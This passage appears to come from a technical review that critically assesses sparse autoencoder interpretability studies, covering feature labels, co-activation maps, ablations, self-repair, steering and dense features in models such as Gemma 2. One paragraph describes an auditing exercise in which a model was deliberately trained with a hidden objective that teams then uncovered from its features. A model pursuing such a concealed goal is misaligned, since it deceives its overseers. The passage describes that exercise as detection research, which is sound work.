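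Even with better test data, these scores would not reveal a feature's role, because they all compare a label only with the feature's activations. If we deleted every layer after the SAE's, the model could no longer produce sensible text, but every label would keep the same score. For the earlier copying feature, the label "a name that has already appeared" would be equally accurate whichever of the possible roles the feature had. This also helps explain why features of randomly initialised transformers can get good scores.

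### Features that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped features by whether they are active in the same stretches of text. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE features at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then measured how strongly each pair of features was associated. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is a correlation for yes-or-no data:

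$$\varphi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of blocks where both features are active, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers where only one is active, and $d$ is the number where neither is.

When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose divided roughly into short messages and dialogue in one group and long scientific papers in another. The researchers called the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain, because features in the same group also tended to have similar directions. A classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions.

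This is strong evidence that the pattern isn't due to chance, but shared vocabulary could easily produce it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks contain code, and one feature responds to semicolons and another to the word "return". Each is active in 90 of the code blocks and nowhere else. Within the code blocks they are independent, so both are active in 81. Then $a=81$, $b=c=9$ and $d=901$, which gives $\varphi=0.89$. The two features would almost certainly end up in the same lobe, even if no part of the model used them together.

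The similar directions don't rule this out, because tokens from the same kind of document may have similar activations. The SAE could also make the directions more similar, since Dorrell's analysis implies that the sparsity penalty can tilt a feature's direction towards those of features that are often active with it. A comparison with random directions controls for neither effect. It would be more informative to repeat the analysis on a randomly initialised model, or to check whether the mathematics features are active on arithmetic problems written entirely in words.

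Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms among directions, such as man to woman and king to queen, and at first found mostly noise. One cause was a surface property, word length, which accounted for the largest principal component of Gemma's activations at layer 0. Removing such distractors made the pattern for countries and capitals much clearer.

### An atlas of 270 parcels

In July 2026, Sun, Lu and colleagues produced a much more detailed map in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They collected 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and information retrieval, from 5,683 papers, along with datasets that test them. They then gave models the questions with their correct answers, recorded how strongly each SAE feature was active while the model processed each answer, and averaged these strengths within each sentence.

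Sun and colleagues clustered features from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, after discarding those active on 3% of sentences or fewer and those that responded too broadly. They grouped features by how similarly the features responded across sentences, with a small penalty for combining distant layers. This produced 270 groups, which they call parcels. A language model named and described each parcel from its keywords, the mix of datasets that activated it and its 50 most activating examples.

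The test of the descriptions used up to 500 examples from each of 40 held-out datasets. A language model read each example and used the descriptions to estimate how active the parcels would be. These estimates matched the actual activations better than estimates based on random clusters, on neurons or on keywords alone. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply to new text, which many labelling studies don't test.

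The comparison with keywords also weakens the idea that the descriptions are just word lists, but vocabulary could still cause the activations. If a parcel responded only to words common in crime stories, the description "reasoning about illegal acts" could predict its activity better than a list of ten such words, because the description also suggests crime words missing from the list.

Format is an equally plausible cause. Each dataset has its own question and answer format, so features that respond to "true" and "false" as answers would form a parcel even if the questions required different reasoning. Two parcels are named "Binary Fact-Check" and "Affirmation Detector", and these names would fit features that track either a checking process or a yes-or-no format. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the same questions in several formats and seeing whether the same parcels respond.

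The atlas also distinguished refusals from harmful compliance, with an average score of 0.992 in Gemma 2 2B, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. However, the detector used activations from the finished response. Refusals and instructions for a crime contain very different words, so features that track only wording could do just as well.

Sun and colleagues did go beyond description. For each capability, they suppressed the parcels most strongly linked to it, and this lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But they had chosen the links partly by measuring how such interventions affected datasets for that capability, so some difference was to be expected. The suppression was also severe. For a parcel with features $f$, it changed the stream at a given layer to

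$$h'=h-\sum_f m_f\,\phi_f$$

where $\phi_f$ is the feature's direction and $m_f$ is the highest strength recorded for it anywhere. This subtracts the maximum even on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it pushes the stream well beyond simple removal. The unrelated parcels came from a random draw and need not have disturbed the stream by the same amount.

### Few shared features between spatial tasks

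The strong claim that each task has its own parts predicts that different tasks will activate different features. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested three types of spatial task in March 2026:

- Relations: from statements such as "B is left of A", work out where one object is relative to another.
- Orientation: follow a series of turns and name the final direction.
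- Programs: start at the coordinates (0, 0, 0), carry out a list of movements and give the final position.

They found that only 12–18% of features overlapped between tasks, and concluded that the tasks rely on largely distinct sets of features.

The wording of the prompts alone could produce this result. The orientation prompts mention north and turning, the program prompts mention units and coordinates, and the relation prompts mention none of these. A feature for compass directions would therefore be active only in the orientation task, even if the model used the same spatial computations for all three. Studies that compare which neurons are active in different cognitive domains have to rule out the same explanation.

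An and colleagues also wrote the same tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic, and found that the features overlapped only partly between languages. The overlap was even lower when they ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer. They interpret this as different internal pathways leading to similar behaviour. But if changing the language can reduce overlap when the task stays the same, low overlap between differently worded tasks is weak evidence that they involve different computations.

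Another problem is that An and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each task, at whichever layer gave the best results for a linear classifier or regression on that task. Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same activations can share less than half of their features, so 12–18% may not be unusually low for SAEs trained on different data and possibly different layers. The SAE for Qwen2.5-7B also had 114,688 features but was trained on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, or about three tokens per feature. An and colleagues don't say how they matched or counted shared features, so the percentage is hard to compare with other results.

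They also removed the most important spatial features and reported that accuracy on orientation questions fell by 29%. But the best model answered only 28% of these four-option questions correctly, so accuracy could not have fallen by 29 percentage points. A relative fall of 29% would leave accuracy at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fall is hard to interpret as the loss of a spatial skill, because the model barely had that skill to begin with.

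A fairer comparison would vary the task while keeping the words the same. Researchers could write two prompts with the same list of movements, then end one with a question about the final position and the other with a question about the number of movements to the right. Features specific to spatial updating should respond more to the first question, and features for the vocabulary should respond equally to both.

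### What attention heads write

Some researchers describe what a model component adds to the stream as well as when it is active. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers that process images. Models in the CLIP family map text and images into the same vector space, so short phrases can describe the direction an attention head writes.

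Basile and colleagues looked for five phrases to describe each head's full output and another five to describe its largest principal component. For one head in OpenCLIP-L, all the phrases in both lists described photos containing particular letters of the alphabet. For another head, labelled "scenery", the two lists had little in common. A single principal component can therefore capture a head's specialisation, but some heads' specialisations are spread over several components.

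They also compared the heads' components on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with those on 13 other datasets. In early layers, the components were nearly the same across datasets. In the last layers, only a few heads stood out on each dataset. A head whose phrases concern numbers stood out on two datasets of digits, MNIST and SVHN, as we would expect from its description.

The final output in these models is roughly the sum of their components' outputs, so a late head's direction directly affects how the model classifies an image. Basile and colleagues kept only the 5% of heads that best suited each task and left everything else out of this sum. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the full model and 0.33 for a random 5% of heads.

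This is better evidence for a role than a label alone. It supports the claim that the chosen heads have specialised outputs, but it doesn't show that they are self-contained mechanisms, because they computed those outputs inside the intact model and still depended on everything earlier components had written. The experiment also selected whole heads, not single principal components, and only in image models.

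### Clusters designed to ignore vocabulary

The lobes, the atlas and the spatial tasks leave open whether the groups reflect words or computations. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) tried to remove words from the comparison to find "computational modes", groups of predictions that a model processes similarly whatever the words are.

Kerce trained a small transformer with six layers and six attention heads per layer on instructional text for schoolchildren. It divides the residual stream into two parts:

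$$x=x_t+x_e$$

The token part $x_t$ is the embedding of the current token and stays fixed through all the layers. The context part $x_e$ starts at zero and accumulates everything the attention heads and MLP blocks write.

Raw activations at layer 5 clustered by token type, with separate clusters for punctuation, function words and verbs. The architecture makes this likely, because the token's embedding remains in the stream at full strength. The raw vectors also have 768 dimensions, twice the model's 384. If Kerce concatenated the embedding with the rest of the stream, half of each vector was the embedding.

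For the alternative clusters, Kerce took 163 measurements of each prediction. None of them records which token is present or where it is. They cover:

- the probability of the model's final choice at each layer, and its lead over the runner-up;
- the layer from which the choice no longer changes, and how long the model keeps predicting the correct token;
- the strongest attention that each head pays to any earlier position;
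- how sharply each head focuses its attention.

Ten clusters of these measurements, taken from 10,000 predictions, appeared to have distinct profiles. The model's prediction settled early in a cluster containing section headers and late in one containing pronouns and the people they refer to.

Kerce compared the two sets of clusters with the adjusted Rand index. Two clusterings agree on a pair of predictions if both put the pair together or both keep it apart. The index corrects the amount of agreement for chance:

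$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{\text{maximum agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The score was 0.008, which Kerce takes to confirm that the measurements capture computation rather than vocabulary.

An index near 0 means only that the two clusterings are nearly unrelated. Assigning each prediction to one of ten clusters at random would give a similar index. Kerce designed the measurements to exclude token identity, so low agreement was likely whether or not the measurements captured anything about computation.

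The measurements could, for instance, mostly reflect how predictable the next word is. The model's prediction would settle in an early layer for the end of a fixed phrase and in a late layer for an unusual word, and both can follow the same type of token. Clusters based on difficulty would match token type poorly, even if the model used the same mechanisms for easy and hard predictions. A larger analysis of 50,453 tokens fits this reading. It found 555 clusters, organised mainly by the layer at which the prediction settled, and left 54% of the tokens unassigned.

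High agreement wouldn't have been evidence against computational modes either, because if a model had separate mechanisms for punctuation, correct computational clusters would partly match the token clusters.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) also describe how activations change through the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they plotted each coordinate of the stream against its rate of change and counted about 11 rotations on average, compared with almost none when they shuffled the layers. They did not compare tasks, and any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, so we can't infer a coordinate's role from the rotations.

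### Kerce's ablation test

Kerce also removed attention heads to see which tasks suffered. Such tests often find little effect because other parts compensate, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Kerce argues that a different training loss can reduce this redundancy. Ordinary training scores only the prediction after the last layer. Kerce's main model also had to predict the next token after every earlier layer:

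$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{final}}+0.1\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\frac{\ell+1}{6}\,\mathcal L_\ell$$

A control model had the same architecture and training data but only the final loss. Kerce removed pairs of heads from layer 5, the last layer. "Entity" heads attend to mentions of people and things, and "anchor" heads attend to words that mark sentence structure. The third task uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs general knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. The main results give the change in the probability of the correct answer:

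| Task | Test cases | Heads removed | Loss at every layer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce reports that effects in the main model were 5 to 23 times larger than in the control and concludes that different tasks use different heads.

The figure of 23 comes from dividing 1.15 by 0.05, and neither number is distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval is −0.38% to 3.12% for the main model and −0.12% to 0.23% for the control. The effects varied much more from case to case in the main model, with a standard deviation of 6.32% compared with 0.63% in the control. This suggests that the main model's individual predictions were more sensitive to the loss of these heads, but not that the heads help with Winograd schemas.

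The capitalisation result is the largest, but it comes from eight cases and the paper reports it inconsistently. A heatmap of the same ablations gives −2.7% for the main model instead of −11.4%, and −0.7% for the control instead of −2.1%. Kerce doesn't explain the discrepancy. The heatmap's largest effect is in the control model, where removing the entity heads reduced performance on gender by 3.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the control absorbs all damage, although Kerce takes it as a sign that tasks are entangled in that model.

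To show that each pair of heads is specific to one task, we would need to know how removing each pair affects both tasks. In the main model, removing the entity heads changed the gender result by only −0.2%, which supports the claim. Kerce states that the anchor heads barely affect capitalisation, but reports no number for this and no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Because the two models were trained separately, heads 4 and 5 of the last layer may have different roles in each, so removing them isn't necessarily the same test in both models.

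Kerce found better support by gradually scaling the entity heads' attention from zero to 1.5 times its normal level. Capitalisation improved smoothly as attention increased, over a range about four times as wide as in the control, so the entity heads in this small model probably do contribute to capitalisation.

Even so, the experiment doesn't test the computational modes. Kerce chose the heads by inspecting attention patterns, not from the clusters, and didn't compare the effects of the ablations on predictions from different clusters. A direct test would be to remove the heads most active in the pronoun cluster and check whether predictions in that cluster get worse by more than equally difficult predictions in other clusters.

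### From a description to a test

Labels and maps are most useful for proposing roles to test. A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, too many for researchers to test each one carefully. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which developers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. One team looked at features that were active when the model behaved in potentially concerning ways, read the training texts that activated the same features, and quickly identified the objective. The developers knew the objective and could check the team's answer, so this approach could work even if the features weren't the model's own units.

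Activation records can also rule out some proposals. If a feature is inactive throughout a prompt, removing it changes nothing, so it can't be necessary for that prompt. The concept it represents may still matter, since another feature may have absorbed it.

A proposal is worth testing if it predicts something that a simpler explanation doesn't. For example, one of Sun and colleagues' parcels is labelled "Contradiction Analysis", and its description mentions cue words such as "not". "The shop is open. The shop is closed" is a contradiction without "not", while "The shop is not open. The shop is closed" contains the word but is consistent. If the parcel is more active on the first pair, vocabulary is less likely to explain its activity, and an intervention is worth trying. If the parcel helps detect contradictions, strengthening it on a consistent pair should make the model more likely to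 call the pair contradictory, without making it more likely to answer "no" to unrelated questions.

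## What happens when a single feature is removed or amplified

Researchers test the role that labels or maps suggest for a feature by changing the feature's strength while the model processes a prompt, then comparing the model's predictions with and without the change.

### The steps of an intervention

To remove or amplify one SAE feature, a researcher:

1. runs the model up to the SAE's layer and records the residual stream $h$ at a chosen token;
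2. encodes $h$ to get the strength of every feature;
3. changes the strength $\alpha_j$ of one feature, to zero for removal or to a higher value for amplification;
4. decodes the edited strengths into a new activation;
5. puts this activation into the model in place of $h$, runs the remaining layers and records the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token.

If $\hat h$ is the SAE's full reconstruction, removing the feature gives $\hat h-\alpha_j\phi_j$. Comparing the result with the unmodified model would be misleading, because $\hat h$ already differs from $h$. Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.80, and this falls to 0.70 when $\hat h$ replaces $h$. If removing the feature then lowers it to 0.68, the total fall is 0.12, of which the SAE's reconstruction error caused 0.10 and removing the feature caused 0.02.

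There are two ways to avoid this. One is to compare $\hat h-\alpha_j\phi_j$ with $\hat h$, so that both runs contain the same error. The other is to add the error back:

$$(\hat h-\alpha_j\phi_j)+(h-\hat h)=h-\alpha_j\phi_j$$

and compare the result with the unmodified model. Both methods subtract the same vector, but from different starting points, and the later layers are nonlinear, so the measured effects can differ.

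Comparing the run without the feature to a run on the SAE's full reconstruction isolates the feature's effect, but in a model that the SAE has already altered. If the SAE missed a second copy of the feature's information, that copy is absent from both runs, and the feature may look more important than it normally is. Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations preserves everything the SAE missed, so it is better for testing what the unmodified model depends on. However, the error may contain part of the same concept, which makes the removal incomplete.

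The control features should also be active on the text being tested. Features drawn at random from a large dictionary usually aren't, so they are a weak control. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, selected features that were more active on more story-like texts, including 2,529 features in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the selected features together, the increase in next-token loss had a correlation of 0.86 with how story-like the text was, compared with 0.07 for random sets of the same size. But removing features that are more active on stories disturbs stories more, whatever the features do. A fairer control would be features that are equally active on stories but unrelated to narrative. Removing the selected features also made generated text less story-like, which is better evidence that they matter for narrative.

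### How much a removal removes

Zero is a natural replacement value for a sparse feature because the feature is inactive on most tokens, but a part that is active on every input may never normally be zero.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how far such a replacement can go. They studied individual neurons and other directions taken from the model's weights, in models that judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing it with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

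$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}\qquad\text{where } m=\frac{a+a'}{2}\text{ and }\Delta=a'-a$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer indicates which one the model has read. A dose of $-1$ sets it to its value for the other statement.

Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is then a dose of $-1.5$, which goes beyond the value for the false statement. If the two activations are 5 and 4, setting the activation to zero is a dose of $-9$. An experiment meant to remove information can therefore push the model strongly towards the opposite answer. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts is neutral overall, but can still give a large dose when a pair's activations are close together.

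### Self-repair

In self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, later components offset part of the damage from a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate, and that late MLP blocks lower the score of the model's top prediction. The models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports imperfect, noisy self-repair on ordinary text after the removal of single attention heads. A small set of neurons that erase earlier contributions accounts for some of this self-repair.

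Self-repair can hide a feature's role when the feature is removed. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the logit of the correct word, and a backup head adds 3 only when the feature is missing. Removing the feature then leaves the logit unchanged, even though the feature contributed the full 3 in the intact model.

Now suppose there is no backup, but a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the feature adds. In the intact model, the feature's contribution of 3 becomes a net contribution of 2. Removing the feature also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 3. No component has taken over the feature's job, even though the smaller drop looks like partial repair.

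Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair mostly works in this second way. They first identified one or two "core" neurons in each of four models that together accounted for 53–57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They then gave these neurons different doses and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. If a part switches on as a backup, its contribution should stay flat until the core signal is weak enough, then rise. If it always opposes the core, its contribution should follow a straight line:

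$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is part $r$'s contribution when the core neurons are at the midpoint, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on them. Of the 81 parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning the part opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads tested on completing a sentence with the right name followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

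This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, although two intermediate doses can't rule out a gentle curve. Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false judgements in detail, chose parts whose directions were linked to words for truth or falsity, and did not test SAE features. It is therefore unclear how often removing a feature activates a true backup.

A small effect after removal is weak evidence that a feature has no role, because other features may compensate for its loss. Researchers can remove the feature together with its suspected backups, or hold later components at their original outputs to measure the feature's direct effect on the logits. The second approach works best near the end of the model, because earlier features act mainly through the components it holds fixed.

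### One feature in many contexts

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removes the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and compares the resulting changes in the logits. The paper studies the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, each with about 65,000 features.

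For each context, they subtracted the logits for the full reconstruction from the logits after removal. This gives a vector $\Delta_i$ with one number for every token in the vocabulary. They then divided each vector by its length to get a direction $v_i$, and measured how well the directions from $n$ contexts agree:

$$C_{\mathrm{ray}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne k}v_i\cdot v_k$$

The score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of effects. It is 1 if removal always changes the logits in the same direction and 0 if the effects are all perpendicular to each other. Hoang and colleagues call the effects a "directed ray" if the score is at least 0.80 and nearly all the variation lies along one line.

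A low score can have several causes. If two of four effects point one way and two point the opposite way, the score is $-1/3$, although all four lie on one line. Hoang and colleagues therefore also test whether the effects are opposite along an axis, point in a few distinct directions, or fill only a few dimensions. They call the effects diffuse if they spread over many dimensions, and undefined if they fit none of these descriptions.

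They expected the pattern to depend on the type of feature. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as a fact about France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. They looked for these features using five tasks:

- Literal Sequence Copying: a random series of words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
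- Word Content: the prompt links pairs of trigger words to answers, and the model must find a pair among distracting words and give its answer.
- PrOntoQA: the model completes rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- Token Translation: after several examples, the model translates a new word, such as "apple" into "Apfel".
- RAVEL: the model names the country that a city is in.

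Hoang and colleagues treat RAVEL as the value-like task and the first three tasks as pointer-like. Translation is a mixture of the two, because the prompt sets the operation but the answer depends on vocabulary learned in training. They still include the translation features in their pointer-like totals.

The table gives the percentage of features in each class. It combines all the low-dimensional classes and excludes features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

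| Effects on the logits | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 61.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 66.5 |
| Diffuse | 24.1 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 31.0 |
| Low-dimensional | 14.0 | 36.3 | 30.3 | 1.3 |
| Directed ray | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Opposite directions on one axis | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A few distinct directions | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

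Directed rays are rare among both types, accounting for 25 of 10,632 value-like features and 3 of 239 pointer-like ones. So at this layer, removing a feature almost never has the same effect on the logits in every context. Features may have more consistent effects on nearby layers, since the logits also reflect how later components process the change.

The evidence that value-like features have more structured effects is weaker than the table suggests. Any eight effects fit in eight dimensions, so a feature with exactly eight usable contexts can pass every published threshold for an eight-dimensional pattern even if its effects are all perpendicular to one another. Pointer-like features are active on nearly every example of their task, so they should have far more than eight contexts. Many value-like features are active much less often, and 45% of those selected had too few contexts to classify.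 Some of the low-dimensional results may therefore come from small samples. Hoang and colleagues treat results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory but still include them in these totals.

### Removing small groups of features

Hoang and colleagues also removed all the features selected for each pointer-like or mixed task at once, at the last token of the prompt. This time they added the reconstruction error back. They used only examples that the model normally answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. As controls, they removed 20 sets of other features that matched the selected ones in number, frequency of activation and average strength. The table gives accuracy after removing the selected features, with the average for the controls in brackets:

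| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Token Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

For Word Content, removing only 9 of the TopK SAE's 65,000 features cut accuracy to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for the controls. This is strong evidence that the group matters for the task, although individual features may not be necessary. The choice of SAE also makes a large difference. Removing five features reduced copying accuracy by 35 percentage points with the TopK SAE, but by only 4 with the ReLU SAE.

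It is less clear that these features have roles specific to pointer-like tasks. The researchers selected every feature that was active at the last token on at least 90% of examples, and also on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the groups of related prompts. A feature active on nearly all text would also pass, and the model might need it for any prediction. Matching the controls for activity reduces this concern, but if the researchers matched them by activity on the task itself, the match could not be exact, because the selection had already taken nearly all the most frequently active features. Removing the same groups of features while the model does unrelated tasks would better test whether their roles are specific.

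### Do value-like and pointer-like features form separate populations?

None of the features selected for the other four tasks was also selected for RAVEL, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the ReLU SAE, the RAVEL set contains 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary. The PrOntoQA set contains 78, and a random set of that size would share about 15 features with the RAVEL set.

But the selection methods could easily produce this result. For RAVEL, Hoang and colleagues searched for a small set of features to transfer from one prompt to another. For example, transferring the right features from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language or continent. This search favours features whose strengths differ between cities, because transferring a feature that is equally active on every prompt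 changes nothing.

The activity threshold for the other tasks favours the opposite kind of feature. A feature for France would fail it, because France doesn't appear in 90% of prompts made from random words. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model separates facts from operations. A fairer comparison would use the same method for every task, for example by also searching for features that transfer the copied word from one prompt to another. Hoang and colleagues limit the result to the selected sets and don't claim that the whole dictionary divides this way.

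### A fixed job without a fixed output direction

A pointer-like feature can have a consistent role even though its effects are scattered. Suppose a feature's only role is to make later attention heads copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and removing it lowers only the logit of that word. If the words in three prompts are "apple", "car" and "river", the three effects are perpendicular and $C_{\mathrm{ray}}$ is 0. With 64 different words, the effects would span 64 dimensions, far more than the method counts as low-dimensional, even though the feature has the same role in every prompt. Hoang and colleagues make the same point about copying.

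Removing a feature that copies words from the prompt should affect different logits in different prompts, but removing a feature with no consistent role could have equally scattered effects. The spread of the effects therefore doesn't distinguish the two. A better test would compare each effect with what the prompt requires. Removing a copying feature should lower the logit of the word to be copied, whichever word that is, more than the logits of other words in the prompt.

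### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that mainly detect patterns in the input from features that directly promote certain output tokens. They first apply the model's final map to a feature's direction to score every token in the vocabulary, then keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues greatly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

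$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is how much the amplification increases $P$. A layer-8 feature in Gemma 2 2B for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produced coherent text about hair.

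Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. This may help explain why Hoang and colleagues found so few directed rays at layer 12 of 26. More might appear in later layers, where features have fewer components left to act through.

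A feature with a low output score can still have a computational role. The layer-8 feature could pass later heads the information that the current word is "primary", and the model evidently used that information when it produced "school". The scores also depend on the list of 20 tokens, so they can miss a feature whose role doesn't involve promoting particular words.

Templeton and colleagues tested four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They checked that each feature's concept was present when the feature was active and that changing the feature produced related behaviour. Neither check shows how the feature leads to the behaviour. The team also chose features that were easy to interpret, so the results may not apply to the rest of the dictionary.

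### Steering compared with simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, compares ways to make a model write about a chosen concept. It found that SAE features steered poorly. Arad and colleagues suspected that the benchmark had used the wrong features, so they repeated the test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The scores below combine the presence of the concept, the fluency of the text and how well it follows instructions:

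| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method that edits activations | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
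| SAE features, repeated test without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their selected features with AxBench's original result. Compared with their own test without selection, scores rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also drops concepts whose features have low output scores, whereas the other methods' averages cover all concepts. The results support using output scores to choose features, but they probably overstate how close SAEs come to the other methods. Prompting the model was still about twice as effective as steering with the selected features.

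In another experiment, Arad and colleagues found that when they selected features with high output scores, the steered text contained the features' listed tokens roughly twice as often. This is less surprising, because the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature promotes those tokens.

Researchers often choose features for steering by how strongly each feature's activity correlates with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest correlations aren't always the most effective. Other features can steer about as well as these if their directions are similar to the direction of a linear classifier for the behaviour. The paper suggests including features that may be split parts of the same concept.

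These comparisons measure how useful features are for controlling a model, not whether they have distinct computational roles. Prompting can control a model better than changing a feature does, even if that feature has a clear role.

### Features that are almost always active

SAEs are supposed to find sparse features, but they usually contain some "dense" features, active on more than a tenth of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these are training errors. They removed the space spanned by the dense features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of sparse features, dense features still appeared. The dense features therefore reflect something in the residual stream.

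As Dorrell's theory predicts for a signed quantity, many of them form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Removing one member of a pair affects the quantity only when it has the matching sign, which can make its role look smaller or more selective than it is. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues assign roles to six groups:

| Role | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Tracking position | The projection of the stream onto the feature's direction follows the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
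| Binding to the current topic | Steering shifts the text towards different topics in different documents |
| Regulating certainty | Removing the feature changes how uncertain the model's prediction is |
| Promoting or suppressing an initial letter | The feature's direction affects the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter |
| Marking meaningful words | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb helps predict the feature's activity |
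| Rebuilding the first principal component | A pair of features lies close to that component |

Of the six groups of dense features, only topic binding and certainty have evidence from interventions on the features. The evidence for the other four comes from the features' activity or directions. Fewer than half of all dense features fit any of the six groups.

The certainty features, for example, have a role that is hard to see in the output tokens. Their directions lie largely in a part of the stream that the final map sends almost to zero, but they add to the stream's length. Before the final map, the model divides the stream by a measure of this length. Suppose the part that affects the logits has length 3 and a perpendicular certainty signal has length 4, so the total length is 5. After division, the part that affects the logits has length 0.6. Without the certainty signal, it would have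 length 1, so the logits would be larger and the prediction more certain.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this by removing the feature, first with the scaling free to change and then with it held fixed. Removing the feature made the model more certain, but the effect was much smaller when the scaling was fixed. This is evidence that the feature affects the model's certainty, and that it does so largely through the scaling. The feature has no fixed output direction, because it scales whatever logits the other components produce.

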